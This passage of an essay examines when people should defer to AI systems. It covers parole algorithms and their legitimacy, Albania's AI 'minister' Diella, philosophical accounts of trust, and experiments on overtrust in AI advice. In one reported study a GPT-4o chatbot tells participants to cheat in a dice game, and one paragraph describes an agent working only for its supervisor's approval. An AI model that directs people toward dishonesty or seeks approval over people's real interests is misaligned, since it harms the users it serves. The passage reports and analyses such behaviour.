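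By Sparks and Jayaram's argument, the second man is freer because he did not depend on anyone's goodwill. The first man depended on the officer's, like the slave with the kind master. She was fair, but she could have refused him because he reminded her of her former husband. He knew that, so he had cut his hair and rehearsed his remorse.

Susienka would say that the second man was owed something he didn't get. The first man sat across from a person who had to decide that he should spend two more years away from his daughter and had to tell him so, but nobody did that for the second man.

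Both arguments can be right, since one is about what the officer could have done and the other is about what she did. But the same discretion that benefited the first man also put him in danger. An officer with no power to release him could have listened kindly but would have had no decision to make.

Which man was treated better probably depends on the officials. If they regularly mistreat people like him, a prisoner has good reason to want the machine to decide, and Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge. Prisoners could be allowed to choose, but the choice would not be very free if the machine took a day and a hearing took six months.

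A region could also let the AI system grant parole but not refuse it. If the system would release a man, no officer could keep him in prison out of spite. If it would refuse him, he would get a hearing with someone who could either release him or take responsibility for the refusal. He would still have a reason to flatter that person, but the worst they could do out of spite would be to uphold the system's verdict.

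This arrangement would reduce security somewhat. On the lenient setting, officers would hear 300 cases. If they released 30 people and chose no better than chance, about 14 would commit serious crimes and 16 harmless people would go home. Officers might choose better or worse than chance after meeting the men. Someone has to decide whether the hearings are worth the risk, and neither the officer's good intentions nor the system's accuracy entitles either of them to make that choice for everyone else.

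### Who may decide, and how

Lazar separates three questions about power: what people use it for, how they exercise it, and who exercises it. Preventing serious crime is a good answer to the first, but Lazar argues that it isn't enough. Power over others raises objections based on individual freedom, social equality and a community's right to govern itself, even when people use it well. A good enough purpose may override these objections, but it can't fully resolve them unless the right people also exercise the power in the right way.

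Lazar gives the example of smartphone contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Apple and Google chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into the work of human contact tracers. Lazar argues that this choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, even if the companies balanced privacy and public health correctly.

A parole board can satisfy the "how" standard by treating like cases alike, explaining its decisions and hearing challenges. The "who" question is who chose between the lenient and strict settings. If the company that sold the system chose, its engineers decided how many harmless people would stay in prison. Lazar notes that the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once, which no individual could previously do outside the proper legal process.

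In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that writers on automated decisions often mistake accuracy, fairness, efficiency or expertise for legitimacy. In their example, you would manage an impulsive friend's money better than she does, but that doesn't entitle you to manage it. This is Estlund's objection, and it is more pressing when the one who knows better can keep someone in prison. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that a good purpose can sometimes make using illegitimate power permissible. Apartheid South Africa's government, for example, was illegitimate, but it was still permissible for it to enforce a law against murder.

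Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of legitimacy, including consent and public reason. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, which is hard to claim for a prisoner who can't take his application to a different parole board. Public reason, John Rawls's idea that political power should rest on reasons no reasonable person would reject, works better for basic rights than for details. Their example of a detail is the balance between the two kinds of error in predicting reoffending. This is a problem for Sparks and Jayaram's condition of acceptable reasons, because everyone might agree on which facts about a prisoner should count and still disagree about how strict the system should be.

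Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. Legislators would set the limits within which experts work. They wouldn't need to design the software, just as they don't set individual insurance premiums. The more equal citizens' influence really was, the more legitimate the result would be. This seems the best answer for parole, since the legislature could openly choose between 40 more people committing serious crimes and 160 more harmless people in prison. But where prisoners can't vote, they have no share in that choice, although they would suffer most of the harm from the strict setting. At the least, a legislature should hear from them before it chooses.

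Even a legislature's authorisation may not be enough if nobody can tell how the system reaches its decisions. John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* that opacity threatens the legitimacy of government by algorithm. Volkov replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) that opacity does so only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to them. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by those rights and obligations in the relevant sense, so critics need another reason to call their rule illegitimate.

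Volkov's first point fits the parole case well. Suppose the man's file wrongly records an assault that another prisoner committed in March. He can't correct the mistake if his letter gives only "high risk" as the reason, but if it mentions the assault, he can reply that he was in hospital that month. He needs to know enough to contest the decision, which is much less than a full account of how the system works.

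The second point doesn't help the board. A machine may have no duty to explain itself, but the board does, and using a machine doesn't remove that duty, because any authority the machine has is delegated by people. Volkov's problem would fully arise only if algorithms governed with no people left to answer for their decisions.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI-generated avatar called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts to private firms. Procurement has long been a source of corruption scandals in Albania. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes Rama as saying that Diella "has no personal interests", a claim close to Sparks and Jayaram's argument.

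It is unclear whether Diella has any legal power to award a contract. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported Rama's original claim that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and noted that the government had given no details of human oversight. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. MIR Online reports that the government would not leave procurement to Diella alone. In the Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister still described bringing AI into procurement as an aim for the autumn of the following year.

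Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, which will work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him as saying that, contrary to what was first said, anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it manually.

Diella, Albania's virtual minister, has no personal interests, but that doesn't protect bidders from people who do. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* cites a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. Neither an investigation nor a critic's accusation establishes guilt. But a firm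 that loses a contract still needs to see why it lost, and to be able to take its complaint to someone independent of the agency who can cancel the award.

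## How the relationship should be described on each account

If officials rigged a tender and had Diella announce the winner, the losing firms could fairly feel betrayed by the government, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed by Diella. Yet people often say they trust an app, or that it let them down, just as they would about a friend. The words they choose affect what they think they owe a system, whom they blame when it fails, and when they feel free to stop following it.

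### Disappointment and betrayal

Philosophers usually treat trust as reliance plus something else, which Annette Baier, writing in 1986, took to be goodwill. In a passage that Hatherley (2020) quotes in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, she says that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards you, and not only on their dependable habits. When someone fails you, you are disappointed if you merely relied on them, but you may feel betrayed if you trusted them.

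Hatherley imagines a thief who has watched a homeowner go out at nine every Monday for a month and plans to burgle her house next Monday. He is relying on her to leave. If she stays home with a cold, she will ruin his plan, but he can hardly say she has betrayed him. By contrast, if a doctor has helped a man manage a painful illness for 15 years and then stops returning his calls, he loses more than a source of prescriptions and could say she has betrayed him.

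Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment instead of goodwill. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, retell her example of a colleague, John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You can reasonably rely on him to do it again and be disappointed when he doesn't, but you aren't entitled to feel betrayed unless he had promised to bring you lunch. Hawley's view explains how clients can trust a solicitor who dislikes them, since he has taken on their case and his motives for doing it well don't matter.

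The navigation app has no goodwill towards the driver and has promised her nothing, though the company behind it may have. On either view, she relies on the app without trusting it. Hatherley draws the same conclusion about medical AI, because AI systems have no motive to act in a patient's interests and can't bear the obligations that trust creates. If a system misses a disease and the patient dies, people look for someone to blame among the designers, the doctors and the hospital. Hatherley also quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin, who said he wouldn't trust a fully programmed automaton even if it were programmed to serve his interests, although he might rely on it heavily.

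A European Commission expert group wanted people to establish a relationship of trust with AI. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects to this goal, arguing that although AI systems meet the conditions of a "rational" account of trust, that account describes only reliance. It also warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

Hatherley's claim that AI systems lack motivation entirely was easier to accept in 2020 than it is now that AI agents pursue goals through long series of actions. But an agent can have goals without having goodwill. Like the homeowner in the burglar's plan, an agent that works only for its supervisor's approval behaves in a way that suits someone else, but not out of goodwill towards them. Hatherley's point about responsibility seems stronger, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent has goals.

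### Trust in functions and trust in makers

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) think accounts like Baier's are too closely modelled on human psychology. People ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the question has an answer even if the car has no will. In their view, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and an AI system's obligations come from its function. A heart should pump blood because that is its function, and a diagnostic system should find disease for the same reason.

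A function can come from the designer's intentions or from a history of usefulness that explains why things of that kind still exist. Simion and Kelp use this distinction to deal with bad design. They imagine a cancer-detecting system that can't recognise the simplest tumours because nobody designed it to. It works as its makers intended, but it is untrustworthy because hospitals keep such systems to find tumours. If its commitments came only from its design, as they might on a version of Hawley's view, it would be as trustworthy as a system that found every tumour.

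This is a useful standard for judging a failure, since a company can't excuse its product by saying that it met its own specification. It is much less clear that applying the standard amounts to trust. Kelp and Simion suggest that betrayal may occur when something fails to do what a norm entitled you to expect, rather than what you merely predicted. If so, AI systems could betray people, because their functions impose norms on them. But a heart has a function too, and someone who says that their body betrayed them after a heart attack doesn't expect an apology from it.

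A system can be trustworthy in Kelp and Simion's sense without serving its user's interests, as their reply to another objection shows. Adam Carter pointed out that YouTube's recommender system could perfectly fulfill its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that the system would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching. That is consistent, but a viewer who wants to avoid nonsense can't depend on such a system. Likewise, an app whose function is to steer drivers past certain shops might do so faultlessly. A driver can't infer anything about her own safety from the app's trustworthiness in this sense until she knows what the app is for, and for whom.

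Kelp and Simion also argue on practical grounds that some AI systems detect certain cancers much better than doctors do, and that people may refuse to use a system they don't trust. But a patient who hesitates needs evidence that the system finds tumours. Calling it "trustworthy" is harmless if the word means only that it does, but if the word means more, she has no reason to believe it. *Trust in Medical AI*, which discusses diabetes apps, proposes one notion of trust among humans and another between humans and AI, both involving reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability. People can safely speak this way as long as they don't conclude that the app has made a commitment.

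The people behind an AI system have usually made commitments, though. Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) holds that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. The driver would rely on her app and trust the company to test its updates, admit its mistakes and not sell her route. If she later learned that the company had hidden a fault for a year, she could feel betrayed without supposing that the app had wronged her.

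Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some people unjustly even if everyone in it has goodwill and every machine in it is reliable. For example, a hospital's staff might all be kind and careful while its software gives too little weight to women's chest pain because it learned from old records that did the same. This is a good objection to trusting the network as a whole, but it doesn't show that the software can betray anyone. A patient who has shown the staff this pattern can still hold them responsible for looking into it.

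On the instrumental account, people need only rely on the system and have reasonable trust in whoever maintains it. They could trust the system itself only if it had goodwill or commitments, but even those might not give it moral standing. On Hawley's view, for example, people can trust a company to honour a guarantee whether or not they think anyone can wrong a company.

### Seven descriptions of an AI system

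People who defer to AI systems describe the relationship in terms borrowed from older ones. Someone may call the same software a tool, a colleague and a guardian angel in one conversation. The table shows what each of seven descriptions would commit people to if it were accurate.

| Description | Why people defer to it | What they owe it | What a failure is | Who answers for a failure | When the relationship ends |
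|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instrument** | It does the task more accurately than they do | Nothing | A malfunction or misuse | Its maker, owner or user | When they put it down |
| **Adviser** | It knows more about the question | Nothing, though they would owe a human adviser honesty | Bad advice | Whoever supplied the advice and whoever acted on it | When they have made the decision |
| **Delegate** | They have left certain choices to it | Nothing, though they would owe a human delegate their backing | Exceeding or neglecting its instructions | Whoever delegated the task, and the maker | When it finishes the task or they take the task back |
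| **Guardian** | It can protect them and they can't protect themselves | Cooperation and perhaps gratitude | Neglect | Whoever appointed it | When they can look after themselves |
| **Ruler** | It protects those who obey and can punish those who don't | Obedience | Tyranny or a failure to protect | Nobody, unless people can remove it | When it stops protecting them, if they can leave |
| **Bargaining partner** | They have agreed to | Whatever they promised | A breach of contract | The system, out of its own property | When both sides have done their part |
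| **Fellow person** | The decision is its own to make | Respect for its claims, however useful it is | A wrong | The system itself | Never completely, since it keeps its claims after they part |

Companies are now building many AI systems to act as delegates. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions on behalf of a user, in line with the user's expectations. A woman who tells such an assistant to arrange her father's birthday dinner defers to it on the restaurant, the time and perhaps the menu. If it books a table and she doesn't turn up, she has let down the restaurant, not the assistant, and she can't excuse herself by saying she would have chosen somewhere else.

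### Which descriptions fit which account

Describing AI as an instrument, an adviser or a delegate fits the instrumental account best. In each case people defer because it serves their purposes, and they can stop when it no longer does. The descriptions differ in how much people hand over to the AI. Someone using an instrument has already chosen the task, someone consulting an adviser wants help choosing, and someone relying on a delegate may not learn what it chose until afterwards. A delegate therefore needs a better track record than an adviser, even if both run on the same software.

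Describing an AI system as an adviser or a delegate can still mislead, because people in those roles have moral standing. Someone who rejects a friend's advice may feel that she ought to explain herself, and an employer who blames an assistant for following his orders has treated her badly. Neither obligation applies to a system without moral standing. A manager who keeps an unreliable AI scheduling assistant because it has "worked so hard" is unknowingly relying on part of the respect-based account.

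Only the last description, "fellow person", belongs wholly to the respect-based account, and it supports deferring to the system only about the system's own affairs. People would need another description, such as "adviser", to explain why they followed the system's directions for getting home.

Calling the AI a guardian mixes the two accounts. A guardian's purpose is protection, which is instrumental. But human guardians are also supposed to care about their wards, and a grateful ward may accept a decision out of loyalty even after she has begun to doubt it. Ben Goertzel's term "AI nanny" raises the same problem. A child owes a good nanny some consideration and can't dismiss her over a single lapse. If people thought of a global surveillance system in the same way, they might keep it longer than its record justified.

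Hobbes's subjects obey their ruler only for the sake of protection, but while the protection lasts, their promise gives them a duty to the ruler. A driver who follows a navigation app for safety has no such duty to the app. If she ignores it on a clear night because she enjoys the old road, she is at worst reckless.

The relationship with a bargaining partner is instrumental at first, since people trade with it to avoid a fight, but trading creates obligations. If an AI system with contractual rights delivered a vaccine, people would still owe it payment even if it had nothing more to sell.

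One way to check whether a description mixes accounts is to imagine that the system stops protecting people but does nothing else wrong. A driver whose app has become useless can delete it without owing it an explanation. If the description implies that she should feel some reluctance, because of what she promised or what the system did for her in the past, the instrumental account alone can't justify it.

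A description can correctly mix competence and moral standing, since a surgeon is both competent and a person. The mistake is to use one to justify a conclusion that depends on the other. A town makes this mistake if it decides it owes a system loyalty because the system has given good flood warnings for ten years. So does someone who takes a chatbot's investment tips because it seems to have feelings.

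### The norms that come with a role

How the relationship is described can also change what counts as good behaviour by the system. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests he look for help elsewhere. This reply would be a serious failure from a mental health app, but it might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser. A user of the tutor or adviser might even feel embarrassed at having raised the subject.

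Earp and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which human relationships serve four cooperative functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Each kind of relationship requires some of these functions and rules out others. The norms can differ for each side. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way round.

Of the seven descriptions, the guardian involves both care and hierarchy, the ruler involves mostly hierarchy, and the bargaining partner involves transaction. The adviser is harder to place because people pay a financial adviser, which is a transaction, but would be right to object if she treated their savings only as a source of fees. Hierarchy is the norm most likely to turn deference into obedience. For example, someone who thinks of a health app as a coach may feel guilty about skipping a run it told her to take, but not about ignoring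 a pedometer.

Most relationships with AI systems also involve the company that provides the system. Earp and colleagues call these relationships "layered", because the company shapes what happens between the system and the user. People who describe the system by its tone of voice easily miss this. For example, an app that sounds like a guardian may come from a company whose only relationship with the user is a monthly payment. The user follows the app's directions as she would a parent's, while the company can raise the price or change what the app recommends.

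Earp and colleagues also examine how AI systems differ from human partners, for instance in probably having no conscious experience and in never getting tired. A night nurse who answers the same question nine times shows patience that the person in her care ought to appreciate. Someone who gets those answers from an app may be just as well informed, and for some purposes better off, but has no kindness to return, because the app is only available, not patient.

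Norms of this kind are evidence of what people expect, but they can't determine what people have reason to do. If a name and a voice were enough to create a duty of obedience, companies could create one by advertising. Roles do matter in one practical way, through liability rules. Earp and colleagues note that how these rules apply to an AI system depends on whether the law classes it as a product or a service.

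### One medical output under three descriptions

A 74-year-old woman recovering from pneumonia in hospital wants to go home tonight because her granddaughter is getting married tomorrow. The doctor would let her go, but the hospital's AI system displays "Do not discharge. Risk of emergency readmission within seven days: 24 per cent." Only the hospital's description of the system changes from one account to the next.

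In the first version, the hospital calls the system an instrument. The doctor checks whether a loose sensor could have affected the estimate, as she would with a surprising blood pressure reading. It couldn't have, so she accepts that her patient has about a one in four chance of an emergency within a week. She defers to the system only on that number. She tells the patient the risk and asks how much the wedding matters to her. The patient decides to go, with a supply of antibiotics and a number to ring. If the patient collapses at the wedding, the doctor will have to account for letting her leave, and she can do so honestly.

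Hatherley thinks medical AI of this kind would hardly affect trust between doctors and patients. Patients would depend on the machine's accuracy, as they do on a thermometer's, but they would trust the doctor who interpreted its output.

In the second version, the hospital calls the system an adviser with more expertise than its staff. The doctor treats "Do not discharge" as a specialist's verdict and sets aside her own view that the patient is well enough to leave. She says, "The system recommends that you stay, and it's usually right." When the patient asks why, the doctor doesn't know, so the conversation is shorter and they talk less about the wedding. The patient can still refuse, but she will be refusing medical advice, which takes more courage than choosing between two risks.

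Hatherley argues that if AI systems come to outperform doctors at diagnosis and at choosing treatments, doctors will be obliged to align their judgements with the systems', and patients will in effect depend on something they can't trust. He concludes that patients may then be giving up part of what makes their relationship with doctors valuable.

Patients can still trust the doctor to know the system's record, to notice when a case is unlike any the system has handled, and to admit when she disagrees with it. These are real commitments, and a patient could feel betrayed if she broke them. But they are a smaller part of medicine than the judgement she used to exercise, and she may find them harder to keep if she has stopped forming views of her own.

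In the third version, the hospital tells its staff that the system "keeps patients safe", and they come to think of it as a guardian. The nurse says, "It won't let you go yet." Nobody mentions the 24 per cent, because the patient has no decision to make. She unpacks her bag and rings her daughter to say she will miss the wedding. If the system turns out to be wrong, the staff will probably feel that it let them all down, and they may not realise that they kept a competent adult in hospital without asking her.

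The hospital's evidence for the number may be excellent, and it is equally good in all three versions. It supports a claim about the risk of readmission, and perhaps a general recommendation, but it doesn't show how much a wedding matters to this patient. A guardian would be appropriate if she were too delirious to weigh the risk herself, but only until she recovered. The hospital therefore needs separate arguments for believing the system and for letting it decide. If it starts letting the system decide just because the system is described differently, it may never notice that it lacks the second argument.

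### Whether people defer to minds or to competence

Philosophers can distinguish deference from moral standing in theory, but people who use these systems may not. Researchers have tested this by measuring how often people follow a machine and what they think it is like.

The oldest of these experiments simulated decisions to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and they had been reminded in the instructions that errors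 could kill children.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| **Changed their answer when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Accuracy of first answers** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Accuracy after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Making the robot more like a person had little effect on people's decisions. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In the second, participants gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9 per cent of disagreements, to a talking machine without a human shape in 68.9 per cent, and to a text-only machine in 65.1 per cent. People who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to change their answers.

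So the participants seem to have deferred to what they took for competence. In the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than they were. If it had been, they would usually have been right to defer. The belief was false, and they had a clue that it was, because the robot disagreed with them about half the time. If two sources make independent errors, they disagree that often only if at least one of them is guessing. But each participant saw only twelve cases, never learned the right answers, and felt unsure from the start. A partner who was right 85 per cent of the time would have disagreed with a typical participant in the first experiment about four times in twelve, which is hard to tell from six.

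Holbrook and colleagues show that people can defer to AI for the right kind of reason but on very poor evidence. Their results don't establish how soldiers would behave, because the task was nothing like real target identification and the participants weren't military experts.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked about minds more directly. They had 410 American adults rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 to 100. Participants then rated its capacity for 20 mental states, half about intelligence, such as planning and memory, and half about experience, such as happiness and fear. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing "ChatGPT's choice". These choices actually came from earlier participants,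 so the advice was no better than their own judgement.

About 57 per cent thought it at least possible that ChatGPT was conscious, though the median rating was only 6. The correlation between these ratings and following ChatGPT's advice was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who thought it had more capacity for experience followed it somewhat less.

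This is good evidence that people can separate the two questions, at least for factual questions such as the population of Colombia. It is weaker evidence about causation, since nobody varied how conscious ChatGPT seemed. Colombatto and colleagues point out that emotional capacities might matter more in advice about relationships or mental health. People who gave higher consciousness ratings reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but didn't act on that trust in the task.

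None of this shows that the participants were justified in deferring. When ChatGPT's supposed choice differed from theirs, they switched 58 per cent of the time, but their accuracy didn't improve. Those who happened to receive better advice weren't significantly more willing to take it. The participants judged ChatGPT by its competence, as the instrumental account recommends, but without measuring that competence.

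The preprint *When Humans Obey AI* seems to suggest the opposite. It presents the Obedience to Artificial Intelligence Scale, a ten-item questionnaire developed in six studies with a total of 972 participants. The items measure how far someone sees AI as a legitimate authority and defers to its directives. People with higher scores were more likely to see AI in human terms and less likely to think critically when using it. In the last study, a chatbot running on GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told people to cheat in a dice game, and those with higher scores cheated more.

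The two findings are compatible. Colombatto and colleagues studied whether people took factual advice, while the scale is about accepting orders, and people may look for something like a person behind an order. But the scale wasn't built to separate authority from moral standing, and someone can see AI in human terms without thinking that people can wrong it. The cheating is also ambiguous, because *When Humans Obey AI* distinguishes a submissive route to obedience from an exploitative one, and high scorers tended to be less agreeable. Some of them may have used the chatbot's instructions as an excuse to cheat, which shows little respect for it.

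People also seem to care more about what the adviser is when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, people who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority, and some did so even when they agreed with the advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This reluctance may be wise, given how little anyone knows about the reliability of AI moral advice, but it doesn't show that a conscious robot would have advised them better.

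In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain how the appearance of a mind is connected to deference. Their paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. It concerns "chain of thought", the intermediate text that some models generate before an answer, which companies often show to users in full or in summary. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system look like something that thinks. Lack and colleagues call this appearance a "vehicle, not a driver" of deference. They observe that everyone agrees human beings think, but nobody would ask many of them to calculate a dose of medicine. On their account, people defer when the apparent thinker also seems to know more than they do.

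That fits the experiments well, but Lack and colleagues go too far in saying that deference requires the appearance of a mind. Pilots follow a collision-avoidance system without imagining that it reasons, and Lack and colleagues themselves say that many people grant authority to a calculator.

Lack and colleagues' worry about displayed reasoning is better founded. The displayed steps may not match how the model reached its answer, and an explanation can make people more confident in a wrong recommendation. They mention a study in which medical explanations contradicted known facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They would therefore discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. That may be too strict, because Lumbroso's suggestion that agents report what would have changed their decision gives people something to check.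 If the hospital's system displays "risk raised by low oxygen on Tuesday", the doctor can look at Tuesday's chart, but she can't check "after careful consideration of this patient's best interests", and that wording may make the patient more inclined to stay in bed.
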